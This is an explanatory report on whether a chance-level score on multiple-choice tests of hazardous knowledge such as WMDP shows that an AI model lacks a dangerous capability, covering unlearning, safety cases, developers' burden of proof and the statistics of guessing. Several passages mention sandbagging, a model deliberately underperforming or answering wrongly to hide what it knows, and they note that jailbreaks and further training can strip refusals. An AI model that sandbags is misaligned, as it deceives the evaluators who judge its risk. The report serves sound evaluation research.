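# Can a chance-level multiple-choice score show that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability?

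## Multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge and how low scores are used

Before releasing an AI model, developers test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Government institutes run such tests too. In some of them, an evaluator gives the model hundreds or thousands of multiple-choice questions about virology, chemistry or hacking and counts the right answers. A high score is a reason to examine the model more closely. Evaluators sometimes offer a score no better than guessing as evidence that the model does not know the material and so cannot pass it on.

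### The parts of an item and the chance level

A multiple-choice item consists of a question, one correct option and several wrong options, which test designers call distractors. Here is a harmless one:

In which unit do sailors give a ship's speed?

- A. Fathoms
- B. Knots
- C. Bushels
- D. Leagues

The correct option is B. The chance level is the expected score of uniform random guessing. For a question with m options it is 1/m, which is 25% here, and for a whole test it is the average of those values over the questions. Partial knowledge raises the score above that level. Someone who has never heard of knots but knows that a bushel measures grain can rule out C, guess among the other three and be right a third of the time.

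The chance level depends heavily on the answer format. If an exam lists four statements and gives credit only for selecting all the true ones and no others, there are 15 possible non-empty sets, so a guesser succeeds less than 7% of the time. With ten statements, there are 1,023 sets and a guesser succeeds about once in a thousand tries. A score of 25% is therefore chance level on the sailing question's format but well above chance on a select-all format.

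### WMDP

The main test used this way is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The team came from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and several universities. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

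In Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, an implementation of the test for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, the model receives a question with four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter. The sample question is about which factor might make a bacterium more harmful, and the options are four named proteins, each from a different organism. The software then calculates the share of questions the model answered correctly.

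WMDP is called a proxy because its questions cover precursors, neighbors or components of dangerous knowledge, not the dangerous knowledge itself. A public exam on how to build a weapon would be a partial manual for building one. Li and colleagues therefore sorted knowledge by hazard, from textbook facts such as the role of mitochondria to something like a recipe for smallpox, and WMDP tests the knowledge in between. For example, research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to designing new viruses. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and a question can address each of these without describing a working weapon. To choose topics, the team first wrote out the stages of an attack. For biology, these ran from the idea through cycles of designing, building and testing an agent to its release. For cybersecurity, they ran from reconnaissance to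 what an intruder does once inside. The team then removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

Li and colleagues write that models with low scores on WMDP "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". Models with high scores are not necessarily unsafe, since they may be unable to combine what they know into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. On this view, knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for helping an attacker, so a low score is stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. This reasoning is sound if the questions are a fair sample of what an attacker would need. Li and colleagues object on this ground to earlier private evaluations, which covered so few routes to harm that poor performance on them guaranteed little about the rest. WMDP has thousands of questions, which weakens the same objection to it but does not remove it.

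### Taking knowledge out of a model

WMDP was also designed to measure progress in unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge. The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. Even a successful jailbreak could not extract knowledge from a model that lacked it. Li and colleagues introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which disturbs the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) when the input is hazardous text and holds them steady when the input is benign.

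Data filtering takes place earlier, with developers removing documents on a subject before training so that the model never learns from them. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering has been the favored safeguard for biological models. The developers of Evo 2, which models DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies filtering to language models whose weights anyone can download. The effect of filtering may depend on model size. The 2026 paper cites experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters in which filtering lowered performance on the removed subject more for the larger models.

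A poor score may reflect too little elicitation more than a lack of knowledge. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, worked examples, room for reasoning, tools or further training. Knowledge is also only a proxy for uplift, which is what developers and regulators ultimately want to limit. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the other resources they have. A model that knows a great deal could still give an attacker very little uplift if the same information is in any library.

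### Twenty-five percent as a target

Unlearning researchers have made chance-level accuracy a goal. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues expect an ideal unlearned model to score about 25% on WMDP and keep its original score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. The main results table in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) marks the method that scores closest to 25% as best. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes WMDP accuracy as reflecting whether the model "has truly forgotten" the sensitive knowledge.

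Other papers don't treat chance as the lowest meaningful score. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives 25% as the chance level but still equates lower accuracy with more successful forgetting. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget economics, as a practice task using MMLU questions, and counted its score of 14.2% as the strongest forgetting in their comparison. But a model that knew no economics would score about 25% by guessing among the four options. Something other than ignorance must explain the eleven-point shortfall, perhaps a tendency to avoid the right option or a failure to produce a valid answer.

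*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the year's most successful results by the usual criterion. The result is for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with about seven billion parameters. The method first uses documents on the unwanted subject to compute a set of directions in the model's activations. A separate small model then compares each query with those documents. If the query is similar enough, the method rotates the main model's activations away from the stored directions; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions (WMDP-Cyber) fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, which is 526 right answers out of 1,987, compared with the 497 expected from guessing. MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%.

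Turani and colleagues state plainly that the 26% score does not show that this model lacks the knowledge. Their method changes no weights, so the content stays in the parameters, and a person with access to them can switch the rotation off and recover the original model. They designed the method for models that a company serves from its own computers, where users never hold the weights, and it may be adequate for that purpose.

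General ability is the other thing to check, as their figures and those of Wang and colleagues for the same base model make clear.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 43.1% | 58.9% | Turani and colleagues |
| RMU | 28.2% | 57.5% | Turani and colleagues |
| Gated rotation | 26.5% | 58.1% | Turani and colleagues |
| Unaltered | 44.5% | 60.8% | Wang and colleagues |
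| RMU | 30.4% | 42.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3% | 24.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Wang and colleagues' own method | 33.8% | 48.7% | Wang and colleagues |

Gradient ascent, which runs the training procedure in reverse on the unwanted text, comes within a point of the supposed ideal on WMDP-Cyber. It also takes MMLU down to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that low WMDP accuracy alone is "insufficient evidence of selective forgetting", even though they keep 25% as the ideal. RMU, meanwhile, costs the model little general knowledge in one set of figures and a great deal in the other, so the name of a method settles nothing about the state of a particular model. (Wang and colleagues concentrate on MMLU topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, which may explain part of the gap.)

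*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* reports identical scores for the gradient-ascent and RMU models after cybersecurity unlearning. Both score 26.57% on WMDP-Cyber, 22.95% on MMLU, and 26.33% on the MMLU subjects nearest to cybersecurity. Two separately altered models that were guessing independently would be very unlikely to match to the second decimal on all three tests. The most likely explanation is that both models answer every question with the same single letter. If so, their near-chance scores reflect a general breakdown rather than a specific loss of cybersecurity knowledge.

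Not everyone accepts 25% as the right target. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) puts the ideal score for WMDP-Cyber nearer 30%, because 20 of 128 sampled questions tested harmless knowledge that a well-targeted method should preserve, such as the command that changes a file's permissions. *SHRED* (2026) finds that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge outside the documents that researchers use for unlearning, so forgetting those documents need not bring the score down to chance. A method that still reaches 25% may have removed more knowledge than intended. A near-chance score may also overstate how much was removed, since *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports near-chance models that regained about 27 points of accuracy after retraining.

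### Where unaltered models score

Capable models that nobody has altered in this way score far above 25%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a programming model from Meta, gives WMDP scores for four open models, which range from 78.1% to 86.4% on biology and from 64.6% to 76.5% on chemistry. The lowest score is more than twice the chance level, and none of the four models is among the newest.

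Evaluators have since moved to harder tests, and newer models do well on those too. Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) compares Beam, a model with downloadable weights, with twelve other open models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The test has 100 questions about practical laboratory work, including troubleshooting failed experiments, with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons. Each model took the whole test three times at its highest reasoning setting, without tools or worked examples. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%. The human reference score is 31%, which SecureBio reports is above the median for expert biologists who answered questions matched to their specialties.

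The gap between the scores and guessing is wider than it looks, because a model earns credit on this test only when it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. The companion Virology Capabilities Test uses the same rule, with four to ten statements per question, so guessing would earn between 0.1% and 7%. Beam scored 52% on the text-only part of that test, against 21.1% for human experts. Reflection AI cautions that the virology test does not directly measure success in the laboratory, or how far a model's help improves a user's experiments. The scores do, however, make it hard to argue that Beam lacks the knowledge being tested.

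Most claims that a model performs at chance are therefore about models altered by unlearning or data filtering. Others are about small models. Phi-1.5B, which is much smaller than Zephyr-7B, scored only 33.4% on WMDP-Cyber in Wang and colleagues' tests before any unlearning, though it scored 53.3% on biology. Claims can also be about abilities so narrow that even a model with wide knowledge may have to guess, and these might include some of the skills needed for deception.

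A model trained on no text about hacking, a model that answers A to every question, and Zephyr-7B with its activations rotated would all score close to 25% on WMDP-Cyber. They differ greatly in how much they could help an attacker who got hold of the weights, so an evaluator can't judge that risk from the score alone.

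## Stating the claim: the steps from a low score to an absent capability

Suppose a model answers 26% of the WMDP-Cyber questions correctly. An evaluator could go on to make any of five claims, each of which goes further than the one before:

1. The model scored near chance.
2. The model does not know the answers to these questions.
3. The model lacks this body of knowledge, in this case how to attack computer systems.
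4. The model cannot do the dangerous task, such as breaking into a power company's network.
5. The model gives people no uplift on the task.

Only the first claim reports a measurement. Each of the others needs a further assumption, and the score does not test any of them.

### What each step assumes

An evaluator who concludes that the model does not know the answers assumes that it would have given them if it did. The assumption fails if the model answers A to every question or deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. *Safety Cases* (2024), a study of how developers could argue that advanced AI systems are safe, recommends training the model further on examples of people doing the test tasks and seeing whether it then succeeds. A model that still fails is more likely to lack the ability, but the examples may be too few, the training may go wrong, or the model may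 be able to do the task in a way the examples do not show.

Using these answers to judge a model's knowledge of a whole subject assumes that the questions are a fair sample of that subject. (Even then, the score only puts a bound on what the model knows.) If a developer filtered training data by searching for words that appear in a public test, the score might fall to chance while the model still knew most of the subject. The choice of questions can also be self-serving. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that commercial pressure to release a model could lead evaluators to pick tasks it does badly on.

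To conclude that a model cannot do a task because it lacks some knowledge, the evaluator has to assume that the task requires that knowledge and that the model cannot get it another way. Giving the model a web browser may be enough to make the second assumption false.

The step to a claim about uplift assumes that a model can't help a person with part of a task if it can't do the whole task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the resources needed for an attack as a ladder. Every attacker already has some of the rungs, such as money, training or equipment, and AI can supply some of the missing ones. A trained virologist doesn't need a model that knows virology but might want help with software or planning, which a model at chance on virology questions could still provide.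 Conversely, a model that can do the task gives no uplift to people who already do it equally well without AI. A claim about uplift therefore has to specify who would be using the model. In Goemans and colleagues' example, "cannot uplift" means that a technical non-expert using the model does not reach the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

Small doubts about each step add up. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could assign a probability to each claim in a safety argument and carry the uncertainty through to the conclusion. An evaluator who is 90% sure of each of the four steps, given the ones before it, can be only about 66% sure that all four hold (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

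### The argument from necessary knowledge

There is nevertheless a good argument for ruling out a capability with a simple test. If a task requires certain knowledge, and questions about that knowledge are easier than the task, anyone who can do the task can answer the questions. A model that fails the questions therefore cannot do the task. For example, someone who doesn't know that sailors measure speed in knots is unlikely to be able to navigate a ship across an ocean, and we can learn this by asking them a question instead of testing them at sea.

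Developers already reason this way. Goemans and colleagues advise testing the "easiest" routes to harm, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities, because a model that can't enable these is unlikely to enable harder ones. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic would consider both of its thresholds for automating AI research ruled out if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. *Safety Cases* recommends easier versions of a dangerous task for another reason. They show how far below the danger point a model is, and a wide margin leaves room for later improvements in prompting and tools.

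The strength of the argument depends on how often a capable model would score near chance. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% probability that a model has the capability, and a model without it would score near chance 90% of the time. If a capable model would score near chance only 2% of the time, a near-chance score lowers the evaluator's probability from 30% to about 1%. If a capable model would do so 40% of the time, the same score lowers it only to 16%. These figures are invented, but they show why both premises of the argument need checking. If either premise is wrong, capable models will score near chance more often.

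The premise that the knowledge is necessary is weaker for a model that can look things up. Someone or something in the process needs the knowledge, but it doesn't have to be in the model's weights. A closed-book test measures what the model has memorized, whereas a real attacker may give it a search tool or a folder of papers. (The evidence on uplift, later in this report, includes trials that give models such material.) Defenders of the argument can reply, with some force, that some hazardous details are hard to find, and that a model ignorant of a subject may not know what to search for or notice when a source is wrong. But the sensitive material was removed from WMDP, and what remains is probably the part of the subject that is easiest to look up, so the premise is weakest for the knowledge that a public test can cover.

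The premise that the questions are easier than the task is plausible for people, who usually learn the basic facts of a field before they practice it. Models may learn in a different order. CSIS notes that AI training favors skills whose results are easy to check, such as coding, and that this has helped cyber capabilities advance faster than others. A model could in principle learn to exploit software flaws by running code, reading the error messages and trying again, yet do badly on questions about the names of the techniques. It can also attempt the task many times, but it gets only one answer to each WMDP question. Facts may more reliably come before practice in biology, where a model has no comparable way to practice laboratory work.

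Evaluators can check this premise by giving the same models both the questions and realistic practical tasks. If models that do well on the tasks never score near chance on the questions, that supports the premise. Goemans and colleagues want developers to justify their choice of test tasks with experiments or expert judgment. Experiments on people alone would not be enough, since they show only which tasks people find easier.

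### Why a low score is not the reverse of a high one

A model can answer a question if it does so under at least one set of conditions. One success is enough to prove this, provided that the model did not get the answer from a cue in the options. Showing that a model cannot answer requires ruling out every prompt, tool or further training available to an attacker, but a failed test covers only the conditions that the evaluator tried. Developers can therefore easily show that a model has a dangerous capability, according to *Safety Cases*, but have more difficulty showing that it lacks one.

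Li and colleagues appear to say the opposite about WMDP, since they treat a low score as stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. The two positions are compatible because they concern different steps. A high score is good evidence that the model has the knowledge but weak evidence that it is dangerous. A low score alone does not establish that the model lacks the knowledge, but if the model does lack knowledge that an attack requires, safety follows.

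Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but passing those tests does not make a strong case that the risk is high either. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the study ended.

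### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Companies present safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and AI researchers have borrowed the method. The simplest safety case for a model is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe in some respect because it cannot do the harmful thing. *Safety Cases* defines this inability as one that persists even if the developer publishes the weights and removes every restriction. A control argument makes the weaker claim that safeguards stop the model from doing harm it could otherwise do, and it is valid only while the weights are secure.

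This distinction matters for some of the models with the lowest WMDP scores. Zephyr-7B scores near chance when its activations are rotated, but that score can support only a control argument, because anyone with the weights can switch the rotation off. *Safety Cases* counts unlearning in general as a control measure and recommends that developers keep checking that a model has not relearned the knowledge. That seems right, given how much accuracy some near-chance models have regained after retraining. Data filtering comes closer to producing inability, although people who download a filtered model can still train it on the missing documents.

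*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers refusal training as support for the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Refusal training can't support a claim that strong, because a model that has learned to refuse still has the knowledge, and Anthropic notes that people can probably remove safeguards easily by training a model further.

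Goemans and colleagues set out a full inability argument for cyberattacks. They start with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down into specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then selects test tasks to stand in for the scenario, in this case capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The developer sets the pass mark by estimating how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search. Finally, evaluators measure how well the model performs, either on its own or when helping people.

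At each stage, Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list of scenarios may be incomplete. A model's separate skills may combine in ways that the individual test scores do not reflect. Hostile states may have better data than the evaluators for training the model further.

This argument doesn't use the chance level, because the pass mark comes from human performance. *Safety Cases* gives an accuracy above 50% on questions about bioweapons development as an example of a warning sign, again without reference to guessing. The chance level has no particular connection with how much knowledge is dangerous, so a model that scores 35% might be harmless. An evaluator who treats 25% as the safe score needs a separate reason.

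In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases present a system as safe because the developer cannot find problems with it at deployment. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, and that test flights are only one part of the case. If they are right, a near-chance score is more convincing when the developer can also show how it kept the knowledge out of the model, for example with records of which documents it removed before training. Such records would give a reason, independent of the test, to expect a low score.

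Inability arguments also become harder to sustain as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on them at first but not in the long run, because models would eventually cross the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) described them as central to safety cases up to that point and applied them to deception, where the claim is that a model lacks the abilities scheming requires.

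### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic placed that burden on itself in the policy in force when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One threshold in the policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. To keep its existing safeguards, the company had to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

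A low test score would have met only part of this requirement. Anthropic had to map the most likely threats and run tests that gave "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills". It also had to explain the results and check that they reflected the model's capabilities rather than a fault in the test. It had to show that its researchers, using the resources of a realistic attacker, could not get sufficiently useful help from the model. They had to test versions without safety training, because refusals could hide what a model could do. The company also had to forecast how much the results would rise by the next round of testing, given further training and better elicitation.

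Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights. It applied the standard as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed it. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

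"Could not rule out" thus describes the evidence, though it is easy to misread as a finding that Opus 4 was dangerous. The policy allowed for the possibility of a long period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not exclude the risk. Whether a risk can be ruled out also depends on the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next standard up, ASL-4.

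Ruling out a capability has since become harder. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but acknowledged that this judgment was more subjective than it would like. Later that month it rewrote the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers of models that can give significant help with weapons make a "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The developer still has the burden of proof, but this is now a recommendation for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally. The argument can also rest on safeguards, so a developer no longer has to show that the capability is absent.

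Other developers' policies are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, and most companies kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development.

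This vagueness can have legal consequences. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time one violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a framework doesn't specify how strong the evidence that a capability is absent must be, a regulator would struggle to show that a developer violated it by relying on a near-chance score.

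## Computing what a chance-level score rules out

A model that scores 25% on a four-option test may still know some of the answers, because unlucky guesses on the other questions can bring its score down to that level. The score still limits how many answers it can know, and that limit depends on the number of questions and on what the model does when it doesn't know an answer.

### The know-or-guess model

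Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and gets all of those right. On the rest it picks at random among m options, so it is right 1/m of the time. Its expected score, p, is then

p = k + (1 − k)/m

and rearranging gives

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

On a four-option test, a score of 25% corresponds to k = 0 and a score of 40% to k = 20%.

Examiners have long used this reasoning to adjust people's test scores. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) explains the usual method, which is to subtract the number of wrong answers divided by m − 1 from the number of right answers. Someone who guesses three four-option questions wrong has probably guessed a fourth one right, so the method deducts one point for every three wrong answers. The same calculation works for an AI model. Zephyr-7B with its activations rotated got 526 of the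 WMDP-Cyber questions right and 1,461 wrong, and 526 − 1,461/3 = 39. Assuming it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, the best estimate is that it knew 39 of the 1,987 answers, or 2%.

The true number could be higher if the model guessed worse than average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score of p on n questions. For a score of 25% on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP (WMDP-Bio), this is 1.2 percentage points. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.645 standard errors above the score, or 27.0%. A model whose expected score was 27.0% would score 25% or lower only about one time in twenty. An expected score of 27.0% corresponds to k = 2.7%, so the model knows at most about 34 of the answers.

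For a score exactly at chance, the upper limit on k simplifies to 1.645/√(n(m − 1)). The table gives this limit for tests of different sizes.

| Four-option test, score of 25% | Questions | Upper limit on score | Upper limit on k | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 1,987 | 26.6% | 2.1% | 42 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 27.0% | 2.7% | 34 |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 28.5% | 4.7% | 19 |
| A short test | 100 | 32.1% | 9.5% | 9 |

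Halving the limit on k takes four times as many questions. To show that a model knows less than 1% of the answers, an evaluator would need a chance-level score on about 9,000 four-option questions or 3,000 ten-option questions.

The formula for the standard error relies on an approximation that fails on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations and found that, with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate. The Wilson interval raises the limit on k for the 100-question test from 9.5% to 10.3% but hardly changes the limit for WMDP-Bio.

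### When the model is wrong

A model within the limit of 34 known answers could know any 34. Suppose 34 of the WMDP-Bio questions cover one critical step in an attack, and a model knows all of that material and nothing else. It gets those 34 right and about 310 of the other 1,239 by guessing, for an expected score of 27.0%. This score is within the limit, even though the model knows all of the part of the subject that matters most. A model that knew only the answers to 34 unrelated questions would have the same expected score.

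The assumption of random guessing is a more serious problem. Frary calls it simplistic, and Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, calls the idea that people either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". People with a little knowledge often do worse than they would by guessing, because a wrong option attracts them. Han (2012) gives an example in *Fixing the c Parameter in the Three-Parameter Logistic Model*: someone who thinks that 1 is a prime number counts nine primes below 20, finds 9 among the options and picks it instead of 8.

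To allow for this, we can replace 1/m with g, the model's success rate on questions whose answers it doesn't know. Then k = (p − g)/(1 − g). If attractive distractors cut g to 15%, we would expect a model that knows 12% of the answers, about 150 of the questions in WMDP-Bio, to score 25%. Allowing for luck raises the upper limit on k to 14%, or 180 questions, compared with 34 under random guessing. If we wrongly assumed random guessing, adding questions would make the estimate of k more precise around the wrong value without revealing the mistake.

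Real models clearly depart from random guessing, though by varying amounts. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the answers of 189 language models to 31,554 questions. They could estimate the models' abilities from the wrong answers alone almost as well as from all the answers, and the two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.943. Uniform random guesses would contain no such information. Their statistical model also allows for language models preferring certain answer positions and falling back on habits when a question is too hard. These results don't provide a value of g for WMDP, so an evaluator would have to estimate g for the particular test and model.

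Partial knowledge causes the opposite error. A model that can rule out one wrong option on every question, and guesses among the other three, will score about 33%. The formula then gives k = 11%, although the model knows none of the answers outright. A score of 27.0% on WMDP-Bio could come from a model that can rule out one wrong option on 305 of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Whether that is less worrying than knowing 34 answers depends on the subject. Someone troubleshooting an experiment may find it very useful to rule out one of four explanations.

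An evaluator can still set an upper limit on what a model knows without assuming anything about guessing. If a model gives the right answer whenever it knows it, the share it knows can't be larger than the share it gets right. A score of 25% on WMDP-Bio therefore allows for up to 318 known answers. A model that deliberately gives wrong answers could know every answer. The gap between 34 and 318 comes almost entirely from the assumption of random guessing, so anyone who reports the smaller number should say why that assumption is reasonable.

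### "Not significantly above chance"

Evaluators often test whether a score is significantly above chance and, if it isn't, describe the model as performing at chance. The significance test starts from the hypothesis that the model is guessing and rejects it only if guessing would be unlikely to produce such a high score. Failing to reject it may mean that the model knows nothing, or that the evaluation had too few questions to tell.

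On a 100-question test, a model needs at least 33 right answers to score significantly above chance at the 5% level. A model that knows five of the answers will average about 29 and score below 33 roughly four times in five. An evaluator could make a "not significant" result more likely by asking fewer questions, which gives a developer who wants to release a model a bad incentive to keep the test short.

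The problem also affects long tests. The rotated Zephyr-7B scored 26.5% on 1,987 questions, which is not significantly above chance (p = 0.065). But the upper limit on its score is 28.1%, so it could know 82 of the answers even if it guessed randomly on the rest. That number is much more useful to someone assessing risk than the equally correct statement that the score is indistinguishable from chance.

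### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, so that equivalence "must be demonstrated" (*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, 2026). The evaluator first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and starts from the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large. The evaluator can claim equivalence only if the data reject this hypothesis.

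The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. The evaluator can run both by calculating a 90% confidence interval and checking that all of it lies within the margin. The upper end matters most for a claim that knowledge is absent. The test at the lower end detects scores well below chance, which can be a sign of deliberate underperformance.

Suppose a panel of biologists decides in advance that a model that knows less than 5% of the answers in WMDP-Bio is of no practical concern. The 5% figure is invented for this example. If the model guesses randomly on the questions it can't answer, the margin is a score of 28.75%. On the full test, a model passes if it scores up to about 26.7%, because the upper limit on its score is then below the margin. On a test of only 100 questions, it would have to get 21 or fewer right. A model that knew nothing would pass only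 about one time in five, so the short test can't reliably show that a model knows less than 5% of the answers, even when that is true. A score of exactly 25% would pass with 361 questions or more. An evaluator who wanted a guessing model to pass 80% of the time would need more than 800.

The margin needs a justification from outside the data. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* set its margin at 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. Justifying a margin for dangerous knowledge would require evidence about how much knowledge is useful to an attacker, and such evidence is scarce. Any claim that a chance-level score is low enough has the same problem, because it assumes a margin without stating it.

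An equivalence test is too easy to pass if the margin is chosen after seeing the results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of how changes to models' activations affect their use of tools, found that all five results it checked fell within a margin of 7 percentage points that a reviewer had suggested. But the paper calls this analysis exploratory, because the outcomes were already known and nobody had separately shown that 7 points was negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results would have passed. It calls these margins "exclusion bounds", meaning that the data rule out larger effects without establishing equivalence. The 2.7% limit for WMDP-Bio is also an exclusion bound, and it becomes an equivalence result only if someone has decided beforehand that, say, 5% is small enough.

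*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) shows how this changes what researchers can report. The paper tested for a position effect in a benchmark for sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user), with a margin of 4.5 points set in advance. With 196 free-form items, the result for the model Qwen3-4B fell within the margin, and the paper calls it a "confirmed null". A multiple-choice version had fewer items and could only rule out effects larger than 15.2 points, so the paper calls that result unresolved. Both results would have been "not significant" in an ordinary significance test.

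A difference can also be statistically significant and still small enough to ignore. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well 12 models solved puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models showed a statistically significant difference, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 passed the equivalence test. Similarly, a score of 28% on WMDP-Cyber is significantly above chance but limits k to at most 6.2%, whereas a score of exactly 25% on 100 questions limits k only to 9.5%. If guessing is random, the 28% score is therefore better evidence that the model knows little.

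Even a very strict equivalence test applies only to what the evaluator measured. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. When the answers were scored, the probability that an altered run scored higher than an unaltered one was 50.07%, compared with 50% by chance. An equivalence test limited the advantage over guessing to less than 0.15 percentage points. Ferrara also ran a positive control, a case where the ability is present and the test should find it. A model trained to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs.

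The untrained models answered at chance, but a simple classifier reading their activations detected whether Ferrara had intervened with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. The equivalence test established very precisely that the models did not report the change, but it could not establish that they contained no information about it.

### Subtopics and related questions

Reporting scores by subtopic can reveal concentrated knowledge. The model that can answer all 34 questions on a critical step would score 100% on that subtopic, which a guesser would essentially never do. This works only if the evaluator has grouped the questions by what an attacker needs. If the 34 questions are spread over several categories, each category's score will rise only slightly.

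Smaller groups of questions also give weaker limits. An early version of Li and colleagues' paper describes a somewhat larger benchmark than the current one, with 240 questions on dual-use virology. A score of 25% on those limits k to 6.1%. That version has only 21 questions on reconnaissance, the stage of a cyberattack where the attacker gathers information about the target. A model that got five of them right would be slightly below chance, but the Wilson upper limit on its score would be 41%, so it could know 22% of the answers. Bowyer and colleagues point out that evaluators can't avoid this problem by relying on the size of the whole benchmark, since questions from different subtasks don't come from the same distribution.

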